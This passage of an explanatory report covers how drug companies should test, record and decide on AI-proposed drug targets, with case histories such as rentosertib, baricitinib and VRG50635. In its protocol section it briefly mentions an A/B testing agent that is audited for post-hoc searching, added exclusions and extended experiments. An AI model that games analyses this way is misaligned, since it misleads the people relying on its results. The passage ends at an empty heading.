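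For dry macular degeneration, Robin chose the experiment and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work. Its leading candidate was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use for glaucoma. Robin's analysis put the drug's effect at 7.5-fold, but a human analysis put it at 1.75-fold. A team could therefore meet a target such as "at least a doubling" with one analysis and miss it with the other, so it should choose its analysis method before seeing the data.

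Robin also proposed measuring gene activity after ROCK inhibition. The measurements pointed to ABCA1, a pump that moves fats out of cells, as a possible new target. The pump may help explain the drug's effect, or its activity may rise as a side effect unrelated to debris. Disabling ABCA1 and adding the drug again would help tell which. ROCK needs the same test, with both of its genes disabled, because ROCK inhibitors also block other enzymes. None of these experiments would show that better engulfing protects sight, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters most to patients.

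In *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, Hazra and Anandaram (2026) write that a credible candidate needs evidence that the drug changes the right target and pathway, in the helpful direction, at a dose achievable in patients and in the relevant disease. The experiments on Co-Scientist's and Robin's proposals cover some of these requirements.

### A protocol for confirmatory experiments

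Scientists run exploratory experiments to find claims worth testing. At this stage they should be free to change the dose, try other cells and follow surprises, since a strict plan would keep them from pursuing good ideas. A confirmatory experiment tests one claim under a plan that nobody can change after seeing the results. Problems arise when a team explores freely and then presents its best result as the outcome of a planned test. The following protocol separates the two kinds of experiment.

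1. **Explore, and keep a record.** The team uses early experiments to choose the cells, the dose and the measurement, and logs everything it tries, including failures. If an agent does the analysis, software should save every version it runs. The company behind the A/B testing agent now audits completed sessions for searches across time periods, exclusions added afterwards and experiments extended once the results were known. No data from this stage should count in the confirmatory analysis.

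2. **Preregister the plan.** The team writes down the claim, model, dose, main measurement, rules for excluding data and statistical test, then deposits the plan where it can't alter it. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, explain that the journal behind the cancer project published the results whatever they were, so reviewers couldn't reject a study because they disliked its result. In a company, someone from another team can review the plan. The dose should not exceed what patients could tolerate.

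3. **Choose the sample size from the smallest useful effect.** For two equal groups, a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a true effect of *d* standard deviations, the number of animals per group is roughly 21 / *d*². An effect of one standard deviation needs about 21 animals per group, and half a standard deviation needs 84. Relying on a published effect is dangerous. With the drop seen in the cancer project, from about 3 standard deviations to 0.45, a team that trusted the published figure would use about three animals per group when it needed about 100. If that many isn't practical, it should look for a less variable measurement or admit that the experiment can't settle the question.

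4. **Write the stop rule.** Unlike POPPER, a confirmatory experiment needs a possible result that counts against the hypothesis. Suppose the smallest useful effect is a 30% reduction in tumour growth. If the drug reduces growth by 5%, with a margin of error running from an 8% increase to an 18% reduction, even the most hopeful figure is too small and the project ends. If the estimate is 20% and the range reaches 45%, the result is inconclusive. The plan should then allow one larger repeat, because unlimited repeats would eventually produce a success. Teams are often reluctant to end projects, so someone outside the team should apply the rule.

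5. **Decide in advance what counts as a technical failure.** The positive control needs enough animals to be informative, unlike the four mice that got doxorubicin. If it fails, the run is void whatever the new drug did, and the team repeats it. If it works, the team can't blame the antibody for a disappointing result. Nosek and Errington make a similar distinction. When the model itself doesn't behave as expected, the experiment may not have tested the hypothesis at all, but when the model works and the treatment doesn't, the result counts against it.

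6. **Test the target separately from the drug.** At a minimum, the team should disable the target's gene, give the drug to cells that lack the target, and try a second, unrelated drug. The plan should say which of these results would sink the target hypothesis even if the first drug works.

7. **Add decoys.** The laboratory should test the proposed gene alongside random genes that are about equally active in the same cells. With 19 decoys, a gene that does nothing special has only a 1 in 20 chance of coming top. A few genes known to be essential should be in the set too, to show that the experiment can detect a real effect. If several random genes also "work", the assay is too easy to pass.

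8. **Randomise and blind.** A computer assigns the animals or the positions on the plate. Someone outside the team labels the treatments with codes and keeps the key until the measurements are final and the analysis is complete. An agent that analyses the data should get coded gene names and no description of the result the team hopes for. Blinding sometimes fails because a drug has visible effects, as when the mice on doxorubicin lost weight and their coats became rough. In such cases a different person can weigh the tumours after removal, without knowing which animals they came from.

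9. **Use an outside laboratory.** It should have no stake in the answer and get the same fee for either result. It should begin with a direct replication, which follows the original procedure closely and tests whether the finding is repeatable. If that works, a conceptual replication can test the same hypothesis by another method, such as a different disease model. Nosek and Errington argue that both are necessary, because a flawed procedure can give the same wrong answer every time, and a new method can't show whether the original result was a fluke.

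## Deciding to advance or stop, and keeping the record

A stop rule works only if the company applies it when an experiment ends, but companies tend to keep spending on a target even when the data are poor.

### Why failing projects continue

In 2004, a Novartis executive said that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004) put the cost of a drug in clinical trials at about $30,000 a day, so the extra year would cost about $11 million. The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure* notes that some companies apply to start human trials despite unpromising data.

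Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, discuss "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to end a project to an earlier, cheaper stage. These strategies conflict with how companies spend money, reward staff and share information, though few people would object to them in principle.

Sunk costs are one obstacle to stopping a project. A team that has spent three years and $50 million on a target may feel that stopping would waste the money, although it is gone either way. *Sunk‐Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project* argues that scientists' optimism makes this bias worse, and recommends formal controls on the decision to continue.

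Rewarding staff for advancing candidates can also lead them to advance weak ones. If managers ask a department for ten drug candidates a year, it will probably find ten, even if fewer are good. Peck and colleagues warn that such quotas encourage staff to push projects forward and game the system. Someone who advances a weak candidate also gets the credit this year, while the failure may come five years later.

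Most projects have a champion, who believes in the idea and usually knows the data better than anyone else. If the champion prepares the committee's slides, the committee may never see the failed runs. After each disappointing result, the champion can also use an AI model to generate a new mechanism or patient group within minutes. Foley & Lardner describe a similar temptation at the start of a project, when a team can keep asking the model for one more iteration instead of committing to a target.

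Persistence sometimes succeeds. *Knee deep in the big muddy* (Drummond, 2015) describes an oil venture in the Libyan desert that found nothing for seven years. When told to stop, the rig superintendent drilled another ten feet "just for luck" and struck one of the world's largest oil fields. People remember stories like this and seldom tell ones about wells that stayed dry, so a company that wants to know whether persistence is worthwhile has to count how many of its doubtful projects eventually succeeded.

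Peck and colleagues recommend dropping goals for the number of drug candidates and showing staff what else the money could fund, so that stopping a project looks like a gain. They also want staff to learn how their early decisions turned out, and companies to explain the approach to shareholders and financial markets. That explanation matters most for small companies, whose share price may depend on one drug. The proposals are sensible, but they come from a short commentary that did not compare companies with and without them.

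### AstraZeneca's 5R framework

AstraZeneca has published unusually detailed figures on an attempt to make better decisions. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviews the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and identifies five things that a project must get right. *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma* explains what most of them involve:

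- The right target has strong evidence linking it to the disease.
- The right tissue is where the drug must act, and enough of the drug has to get there.
- The right safety means a clear margin between a helpful dose and a harmful one.
- The right patients are those in whom the drug should work best.
- The right commercial potential means that the drug would have a market.

The 2014 review also names a sixth factor, the right culture. According to *In Vitro Cancer Models*, goals for the number of projects seemed to have harmed results by drawing attention away from the target's biology. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) reports that before the change, AstraZeneca brought more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average, but they failed more often.

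AstraZeneca adopted the 5R framework in 2011. BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) reports that 19% of the company's drug candidates completed Phase 3 in 2012–2016, up from 4% in 2005–2010. It's hard to tell how much of this large improvement came from the framework.

AstraZeneca changed many things at once. *Six decades of evidence* lists changes in target validation, modelling of drug levels in the body, biomarkers, patient selection, safety assessment and the use of human tissue models. Safety problems caused more than half of the company's project closures in the earlier period, so safer molecules could explain much of the rise even if the targets were no better.

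Some improvement was likely anyway. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* reports that the company's productivity in 2005–2010 was below the industry average, and a company that reforms after a bad run will often do better by chance. A return to the average might explain a rise from 4% to about 10%, but probably not to 19%. Industry-wide improvement is an unlikely explanation, because *Six decades of evidence* finds that failure rates peaked in the 2000s and 2010s.

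The dates are a bigger problem for judging whether the framework improves the choice of targets. Development takes 10 to 15 years, so the company must have adopted the framework after choosing the targets of most drugs that finished Phase 3 by 2016. The framework may have helped it drop weak projects or choose better patients, but the figures contain little information about targets chosen under the framework. BioCentury also points out that the figures cover well-established targets, and that novel biology would be a more informative test.

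A success rate can also rise without producing any more drugs. Suppose a company takes 100 candidates forward and four succeed, a rate of 4%. If it becomes stricter and takes only 21 forward, and four still succeed, the rate is 19%. The company has saved a great deal of money, but patients have no more new drugs. To test such a framework, a company could introduce it in a randomly chosen half of its departments a few years before the others, and compare both the success rates and the number of successful drugs.

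### The GOT-IT recommendations

The 5R framework came from one company's failures. The GOT-IT working group (Guidelines on Target Assessment for Innovative Therapeutics), with funding from the German research ministry, drew up recommendations mainly for academic scientists who hope to interest a drug company in a target. *Contemporary Molecular Analyses of Malignant Tumors for Precision Treatment* describes five "assessment blocks". Several targets from earlier in this account show what each block could catch:

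| Block | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target–disease linkage | Whether the target helps to cause the disease | Cancer cells grew normally without MELK |
| Safety | Harm that comes from acting on the target | Blocking CDK11 was widely toxic in mice |
| Microbial targets | Extra questions when the target belongs to a microbe | Not needed for a human protein |
| Strategic issues | Clinical need and commercial potential | A new drug against TNFα faces strong competition |
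| Technical feasibility | Whether a drug can act on the target, and whether tests can measure the effect | Knowing a gene's link to a disease doesn't make its protein reachable |

A team can work on the blocks in parallel or reorder them to suit the project. A cheap check that might end the project should come early, whichever block it belongs to. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, funders can also use the criteria to judge preliminary work, and companies can use them to decide whether an academic partner's target is worth pursuing.

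*Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products* notes that GOT-IT encourages academics to consider commercial questions from the outset, but that AstraZeneca warned against relying too heavily on forecasts that may be wrong by the time a drug is launched. A target chosen today might produce a drug in the late 2030s, and the market that far ahead is hard to predict.

Both frameworks list sensible things to assess. The company still has to decide who judges the answers and how good they must be.

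### Who should decide

Three groups are involved: the team that runs the generator, the team that tests its proposals, and a reviewer who belongs to neither.

The generator team should supply each proposal's full history and answer questions about it. It shouldn't vote on whether a project continues, because every stopped project makes the generator look worse. The testing team should run the planned experiment and report the result, including failed runs. It may know the experiment's weaknesses better than anyone, so the reviewer should ask about them. But the testing team shouldn't decide whether the project continues either, because its own work may depend on the project.

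The reviewer should have the power to end the funding, because someone who can only give advice will often lose an argument with a determined champion. The reviewer also needs direct access to the raw data and the plan, so as not to rely solely on the champion's slides.

McKinsey Quarterly describes a food company that appointed a "project killer" to do a similar job. He works in the research department but also reports loosely to other parts of the business. He keeps a database of all active projects and continuously compares their costs and benefits, so champions of a failing project get few formal chances to argue for it again. Drugs take much longer to develop than food products, so a reviewer in a drug company would wait far longer to learn which decisions were right.

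When a result clearly meets the stop rule, the reviewer only has to apply the rule, as Verge Genomics did when a trial of its ALS drug failed an efficacy test set in advance. Inconclusive results require judgement. A team that disagrees with the decision should be able to appeal once, but only with data the reviewer hasn't seen. A new argument based on the old data shouldn't be enough, since an AI model can produce such arguments without limit.

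Reviewers can be biased as well. If a company praises its reviewer for saving money, the reviewer will probably stop too many projects, because nobody finds out which of them would have produced a good drug. One remedy is to pick a few rejected projects at random each year and give them the next cheap test. If several pass, the reviewer may be too strict. In a start-up with a single project, everyone may lose their job if it ends, so the reviewer should be an outside scientist who owns no shares and gets the same fee for either decision.

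### How strict the threshold should be

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the target is right, *C* the cost of a wasted programme on a wrong target, and *V* the value lost by dropping a right one. The company should continue if the expected gain is larger than the expected waste:

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *V*)

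Suppose a programme on a wrong target costs $100 million before a Phase 2 trial reveals the mistake. A right target is worth $300 million on average, after subtracting development costs and allowing for the other ways a drug can fail. The programme is then worth advancing if the probability that the target is right is above 25%, which is 100 / (100 + 300).

In the earlier example of 200 proposals, 8 true and 19 false hypotheses remained after one laboratory test, and 6.4 true and 1.9 false ones remained after a second. The table compares the results of taking every surviving target forward with a new drug and with an existing drug that needs only a small trial.

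| Illustrative figures | New drug | Existing drug |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wasted programme | $100 million | $20 million |
| Value of a right target | $300 million | $380 million |
| Threshold | 25% | 5% |
| Net value after one test | $500 million | $2,660 million |
| Net value after two tests | $1,730 million | $2,394 million |

For the new drug, the second test rejects correct targets worth $480 million but prevents $1,710 million of waste. For the existing drug, it rejects correct targets worth $608 million and prevents only $342 million of waste, so the company would do better without it. Whether the test is worth using therefore depends on the project, even before counting the cost of the test.

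These calculations assume that the company can afford all 27 programmes, which could cost $2.7 billion for the new drug. A company with money for only three should fund the best three. If the projects have similar costs and values, its threshold is then the chance of success of the best project it turns away. The value of a right target is also very uncertain. At $150 million instead of $300 million, the threshold would rise from 25% to 40%, and the targets that had passed only one test would no longer qualify. Before a large commitment, the company should check whether such a change would alter its decision. It should also count the benefit to patients, which may be much larger than the profit when no other company is working on the disease.

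The threshold can fall as a project proceeds. Suppose the company has spent half of the $100 million. Its decision to continue should count only the remaining costs. Continuing would waste another $50 million if the target is wrong and gain a net $350 million if it is right, so the threshold is now 12.5%. If bad news lowers the target's chance of being right to 15%, the company should finish the trial, although it would not have started the project at that figure. If the chance falls to 10%, the company should stop, because the expected gain is $35 million and the expected waste is $45 million.

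A threshold also helps show which tests are worth running. If true hypotheses are eight times as likely as false ones to pass a test, passing it can lift a target to 25% only if its chance was at least 4% before the test. A proposal that starts at 0.5% would reach about 4% after one pass and 24% after two. It would need a third pass to reach 25%, so a company that isn't prepared to pay for three tests should probably not start.

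### What the record should contain

A company can't check its thresholds, its generator or its reviewers unless it writes down what they predicted. The record for each proposal should contain:

- The full hypothesis, with the target, direction, disease, patients and mechanism.
- The exact version and settings of each model. A supplier can update a model without changing its name, and the same prompt can give different answers on different days, so the company should also save the output.
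- The data cut-off for the knowledge graph and the language model, and the dates of any web searches. Without these, nobody can tell whether a "prediction" was already in the literature.
- The prompt, including earlier versions. Trying ten prompts and keeping the most appealing list creates the same problem as trying ten analyses and reporting the best.
- All ranked candidates, including those that staff dropped, with the reasons. If another company's drug later succeeds against a dropped target, this will reveal the mistake.
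- Human edits. A biologist who reorders the list or narrows the group of patients may deserve more credit for a success than the generator does.
- Predictions, as probabilities of something the experiment will measure.
- The stop rule, with a date before the start of the experiment.
- The results, including failed runs and departures from the plan, and then the decision, the reasons and the name of the person who made it.

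Furukawa and colleagues include negative controls chosen in advance and checks for data leakage among the established expectations for targets that come from knowledge graphs. The record should also include the results of these controls and checks. Nobody should be able to change an entry, so corrections should be added as new, dated entries. Most of this takes little effort if the software automatically saves the model's details, prompts and rankings.

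Here is a specimen for QLP2, an invented enzyme.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Blocking QLP2 in the cells that line the gut will make the lining less leaky and so reduce inflammation in adults with moderate ulcerative colitis |
| Models | Graph model 3.2 and a language-model agent; identifiers, settings and full output saved |
| Data cut-off | Graph: 31 March 2026. Language model: 31 January 2026. Web searches: 4 May 2026 |
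| Prompt | "Propose novel targets for ulcerative colitis that a small molecule could block." Two earlier versions saved |
| Ranked candidates | 120 genes with scores; QLP2 ranked 7th. Staff dropped 112, with a reason for each, and sent eight to the laboratory |
| Human edits | A biologist narrowed the patients from "all adults" to "adults with moderate disease" |
| Prediction | Disabling QLP2 will reduce leakage in gut tissue grown from patients' cells by at least 30%. Generator: 80%. Reviewers' median: 15%. Past rate for similar proposals: 8% |
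| Stop rule (1 June 2026) | Stop if even the most hopeful end of the 95% range is below a 30% reduction. If the result is inconclusive, allow one larger repeat |
| Result (14 September 2026) | 9% reduction, with a range from a 6% increase to a 24% reduction. The positive control worked. One run void because of contamination |
| Decision (18 September 2026) | Stop. The team asked to try other cells, but the reviewer refused because it had no new data |
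| Reason to reopen | Human genetic evidence that lower QLP2 activity protects against the disease |

The generator gave an 80% chance to something that didn't happen, so its Brier score is 0.64, compared with 0.02 for the reviewers. One case proves little, but after 50 the company would have a good idea of how reliable the generator's "80%" is. Sharing these comparisons with the staff who made the forecasts would also give them the feedback that Peck and colleagues recommend.

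### What regulators require

As of late 2026, US and European regulators have no binding rules on how a company uses AI to choose a drug target. Their documents on AI mostly concern evidence that a company submits to them.

The most detailed US document is a 2025 draft from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible for a particular use, from defining the question to documenting the results and judging whether the model is adequate. It explicitly excludes drug discovery, and even the final version would not be binding. Henderson reports in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the document was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025, and there is no sign that FDA has finalised it since.

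FDA's plans seem unlikely to fill this gap soon. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a newly planned document on AI covers manufacturing and clinical investigations. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes uncertainty after the commissioner and the chief AI officer left, though the acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. Following an executive order, FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence", so searches for newer documents may need to include that term.

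The European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* introduces a reflection paper, finalised in 2024, that covers every step from discovery to the monitoring of approved drugs. A reflection paper presents the agency's current thinking and is not a law. Mondaq's *EMA publishes first draft of reflection paper on the use of AI* summarises the 2023 draft, which treated the use of AI in discovery as potentially low-risk. But if a company used the results as evidence in an application, the EMA expected it to follow the principles for non-clinical research, such as laboratory and animal studies.

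In January 2026 the FDA and EMA published ten joint principles, including a risk-based approach and a clear context of use. It is unclear how far these apply to discovery. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists the non-clinical, clinical, post-marketing and manufacturing phases, while the agency's announcement (EMA, 2026) covers all phases from "early research" onwards. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that the principles are not formal guidance, so the difference has little practical effect for now.

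The EU AI Act is binding, but Article 2 exempts AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A tool made only to find drug targets should qualify. A general-purpose language model doesn't, because its developer sells it for many other uses, but the Act's duties for such models fall mainly on the developer, not on a drug company that uses one. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) notes that most uses of AI in developing medicines will not be subject to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, even when the exemption doesn't apply.

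A company can therefore choose a target for poor reasons, keep no record of the alternatives and still comply with all of these documents. They leave the company to decide the threshold, the reviewer's powers and the contents of the record.

Henderson advises companies to keep records of their data and validation as though an outside reviewer will ask for them. This could happen sooner than a discovery team expects. If a company reuses its target-finding model to choose which patients a trial enrols, and submits the results as evidence, that use could fall within the scope of FDA's draft. The company would then need to explain how it built and tested the model, which is much harder if nobody saved the versions and data at the time.

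## How AI-proposed targets have fared in patients

Few AI-proposed targets have reached patients, and some drugs described as AI drugs act on targets that people chose. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. In 2022 the FDA approved baricitinib for COVID-19, a use that BenevolentAI had found with the help of AI, but chemists had designed the drug years earlier to treat arthritis. Before using a trial to judge AI-proposed targets, we therefore need to know whether the AI supplied the target, a new use for an old drug, or only the molecule.

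### Drugs against targets that AI proposed

Verge Genomics used a platform called CONVERGE to search data from people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The analysis suggested that lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste, work badly in ALS and that blocking the enzyme PIKfyve would help. Horak, in *Verge Starts First-in-human Trial of Its Novel PIKfyve Inhibitor for ALS*, credits a "landmark 2018 study" with identifying PIKfyve as a possible target, and Verge made its own discovery at about the same time.

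Verge's first trial of the drug, VRG50635, began with healthy volunteers. People with ALS were then to take the drug for about a month and a placebo for another month. BioPharma Dive reports that levels of neurofilament light chain, a protein linked to nerve cell damage, rose in a separate early-stage trial in patients. The drug failed an efficacy analysis that Verge had specified in advance, and the company dropped it in December 2025. It was Verge's only drug in trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Verge Genomics drops sole clinical candidate*.

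This result counts against the hypothesis, but neither news report says how completely the drug blocked PIKfyve in patients' nervous systems, so the dose may have been too low or the target may have been wrong. It was also unclear whether blocking PIKfyve was the right approach. Chow and colleagues reported in 2007 that people with two faulty copies of FIG4, a gene whose protein helps PIKfyve work, develop a severe nerve disease. Too little PIKfyve activity may therefore be harmful in itself.

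BenevolentAI's platform proposed blocking Trk receptors, which respond to nerve growth factor, to relieve both the itch and the inflammation of eczema. Researchers already knew that nerve growth factor contributes to itch, and another company had tested a cream against one of these receptors in people with psoriasis. BenevolentAI tested its own ointment, BEN-2293, against a placebo for four weeks in 91 people with mild to moderate eczema. In April 2023 it announced that the ointment was safe but had not significantly reduced itch or inflammation. As with Verge's drug, a wrong target is only one possible explanation for the failure, because too little of the ointment may have gotten through the skin.

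Insilico Medicine has the most advanced drug against an AI-proposed target. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company used its PandaOmics platform to choose the enzyme TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. The software combined measurements of patients' lung tissue with gene networks and text from papers, grant applications and trials, and corrected for well-connected genes. TNIK ranked first after the team limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that many drugs block, and filtered them for novelty and for how easily a drug could act on them.

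Researchers had long studied TNIK as a cancer target and had connected it to several signalling pathways that drive scarring, so PandaOmics's proposal was less new than the word "novel" suggests. But according to Ren and colleagues, nobody had studied TNIK as a treatment target for this lung disease.

After safety trials in healthy volunteers, Insilico tested its drug, rentosertib, in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. They took the drug on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo, for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium as rare side effects.

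The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' own account, reports an average gain of 98.4 mL among the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% range 10.9 to 185.9). The 17 patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

The important result is the difference between the two groups, which is about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the published ranges gives a margin of error of about 125 mL either way, so the true effect could be large or there could be none. The investigators tested three schedules, and the headline figure comes from the one with the best result.

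Measurements of lung capacity are noisy too. Two patients' readings differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. One of them was in the placebo group of 17, where a 600 mL error in one patient would shift the average by 35 mL, more than the group's reported decline.

Blood tests also suggested that rentosertib affects scarring. Levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, fell most in the patients on 60 mg once a day, and patients with larger falls tended to have better lung function. These results don't prove that the drug works through TNIK. Ren and colleagues found that rentosertib blocks TNIK more strongly than any other kinase they measured, but at higher concentrations it also blocks several others linked to scarring, including TGFBR1, a receptor for TGF-β, which is among the main drivers of scarring. Reducing TNIK itself in lung cells produced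 some of the same changes as the drug, which supports TNIK's role in the drug's effect.

In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial in which 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. If half the patients get the drug and results vary as much as in the earlier trial, the margin of error will shrink to about 40 mL, although a year of disease will probably add some variation.

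Even a much larger trial can have mixed results. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a trial of admilparant, a different lung fibrosis drug, in about 1,255 patients. The 60 mg dose significantly improved lung capacity compared with placebo, but the 120 mg dose did not. Insilico describes a "dose-dependent" signal in its Phase 2a trial, but that pattern deserves little weight because each group had only about 18 patients.

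### New uses for existing compounds

In early 2020, BenevolentAI chose baricitinib for its effect on AAK1 and GAK, which help the coronavirus enter cells. Doctors already prescribed the drug for rheumatoid arthritis, so they knew a tolerable dose and knew that blocking Janus kinases reduced inflammation.

Several large trials followed. In ACTT-2, a trial of 1,033 hospital patients, the median recovery time was seven days with baricitinib plus the antiviral remdesivir and eight days with remdesivir alone. COV-BARRIER, with 1,525 patients, missed its main goal of preventing the disease from getting worse, but 8% of patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. In the British RECOVERY trial of 8,156 patients, 12% died within 28 days with baricitinib and 14% with usual care alone.

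Baricitinib is therefore a success for an AI-assisted proposal, but the original reasoning may have been wrong. A smaller trial in Brazil, STOP-COVID, tested tofacitinib, which blocks Janus kinases but has little effect on AAK1. Among its 289 patients, 18% of those on the drug died or had respiratory failure, compared with 29% on placebo. If tofacitinib can help without blocking AAK1, reducing inflammation may explain most or all of baricitinib's benefit. A company scoring the proposal should credit the choice of drug and treat the mechanism as unresolved.

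Before founding Recursion, scientists at the University of Utah used images of cells to look for a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. They switched off a gene whose loss causes the malformations, treated the cells with about 2,100 compounds, and used software to find those that made the cells look healthier. One was tempol, the compound in Recursion's REC-994, an antioxidant that laboratories had used for decades. It also reduced the number of malformations in mice.

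Recursion tested tempol, under the name REC-994, in 62 patients for a year, and the drug met the trial's safety goal. In September 2024 the company reported possible signs of smaller malformations on brain scans of patients taking the higher dose, though neither patients nor doctors reported clear improvement. Longer follow-up did not confirm the reduction, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. The software had chosen tempol for its effect on cells, without first proposing a target, so the failure is better evidence about how well those cells represent the disease than about any one protein.

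### AI-designed molecules for known targets

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks the enzyme TYK2, is likely to be the first newly designed molecule described as an AI drug to face an FDA decision. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion. TYK2 was already a familiar target. Bristol Myers' TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, won approval for psoriasis in 2022, according to BioPharma Dive.

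In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The drug also beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison, according to *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026). *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that the FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027.

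These are strong results for the molecule, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI can choose targets. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is also disputed. BioSpace describes it as "designed with AI", but according to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call a compound that dates from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug".

GB-0895, from Generate Biomedicines, is an antibody against TSLP, an immune signal that an approved asthma drug already blocks. Generate describes the antibody as "optimized using AI", and its Phase 3 trials began dosing in January 2026. Eight months later, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that rentosertib's Phase 3 trial was the world's first for a "generative AI-driven innovative drug". Whether that claim is right depends on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count as "generative AI-driven".

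### Success rates by phase

The most widely cited success rates combine all of these kinds of drug. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-derived drugs (88%) had succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 (40%) had succeeded in Phase 2. The recent rates for all drugs, given earlier, are 47% in Phase 1 and 28% in Phase 2.

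The Phase 1 advantage is too large to plausibly be luck, but Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule. If 85% of well-made molecules passed whether or not their target was involved in the disease, a target with a 10% chance of being right before Phase 1 would still have a 10% chance after its molecule passed.

Phase 1 trials can sometimes provide evidence about a target. Some targets, such as CDK11, are dangerous to block, and Phase 1 may reveal this. A Phase 1 trial can also include patients and measure signs of the disease, as Verge's did, so that a good or bad result is evidence about the target.

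Companies' decisions can also raise the Phase 1 success rate. A start-up with only one drug has a strong reason to continue testing it, while a large company may drop a safe drug because it has a better one. If AI drugs come mostly from small companies, a larger share of them will move on to Phase 2 even if they are no better than other drugs.

The Phase 2 figure is more relevant to targets but much less certain. If AI-derived drugs had the ordinary 28% chance of success, four or more out of ten would still succeed about 30% of the time. The ten also include drugs against familiar targets, so the rate for AI-proposed targets could be higher or lower than 40%.

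### How little a short record proves

Suppose a generator's first five targets reach Phase 2 and two succeed. The observed success rate is 40%, but the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%. If the true rate were 5%, two or more of the five would succeed about 2% of the time, and if it were 85%, two or fewer would succeed about 3% of the time. Rates outside the interval would make the result even less likely.

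| Successes and trials | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 30% to 50% |

A generator with no successes in five trials could therefore be better than the industry average, and one with two successes could be much worse than average. To show reliably that a generator's Phase 2 success rate is 40% rather than 28%, a company would need about 115 trials. It will have replaced the generator long before it has run that many.

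Of the cases above in which AI proposed the target or the use, four have a clear outcome. Baricitinib succeeded, while VRG50635, BEN-2293 and REC-994 did not. One success in four is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 81%. These four are also not a fair sample, because they are the cases that received the most attention.

### What companies announce

Companies publicise good news more readily than bad, which inflates success rates based on press releases. For example, if AI-proposed targets went through 20 Phase 2 trials and five succeeded, the true success rate would be 25%. If companies announced every success but only six of the 15 failures, the public record would show five successes in 11 trials, or 45%. A generator trained on that record would learn the same inflated rate.

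Even a negative outcome that becomes public may be hard to interpret. The ClinicalTrials.gov entry for Verge's trial lists "lack of risk-benefit data" as the reason for stopping, and readers learned about the failed efficacy analysis only because a Verge executive told Fierce Biotech. Positive announcements can also be vague. Johnson notes that Bristol Myers Squibb's first announcement on admilparant gave no effect sizes or p-values for either dose. Companies across the industry often leave out such details, whether or not they use AI.

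Counts of projects can also mislead. Insilico Medicine's July announcement lists 31 drug candidates, 13 with clearance to begin human trials and eight in Phase 1. It doesn't separate the other 18 into active and discontinued programs, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

Timing creates a bias in the opposite direction, because a drug can fail within months but approval usually takes a decade or more. In a young field, the drugs with final outcomes will therefore be mostly failures, even if many of those still in trials go on to succeed. So the lack of an approved drug against a new AI-proposed target is weak evidence against the method. The fairest record follows every target that a company took into laboratory work in a given year and counts "still in progress" as an outcome.

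### Scoring a generator on earlier outcomes

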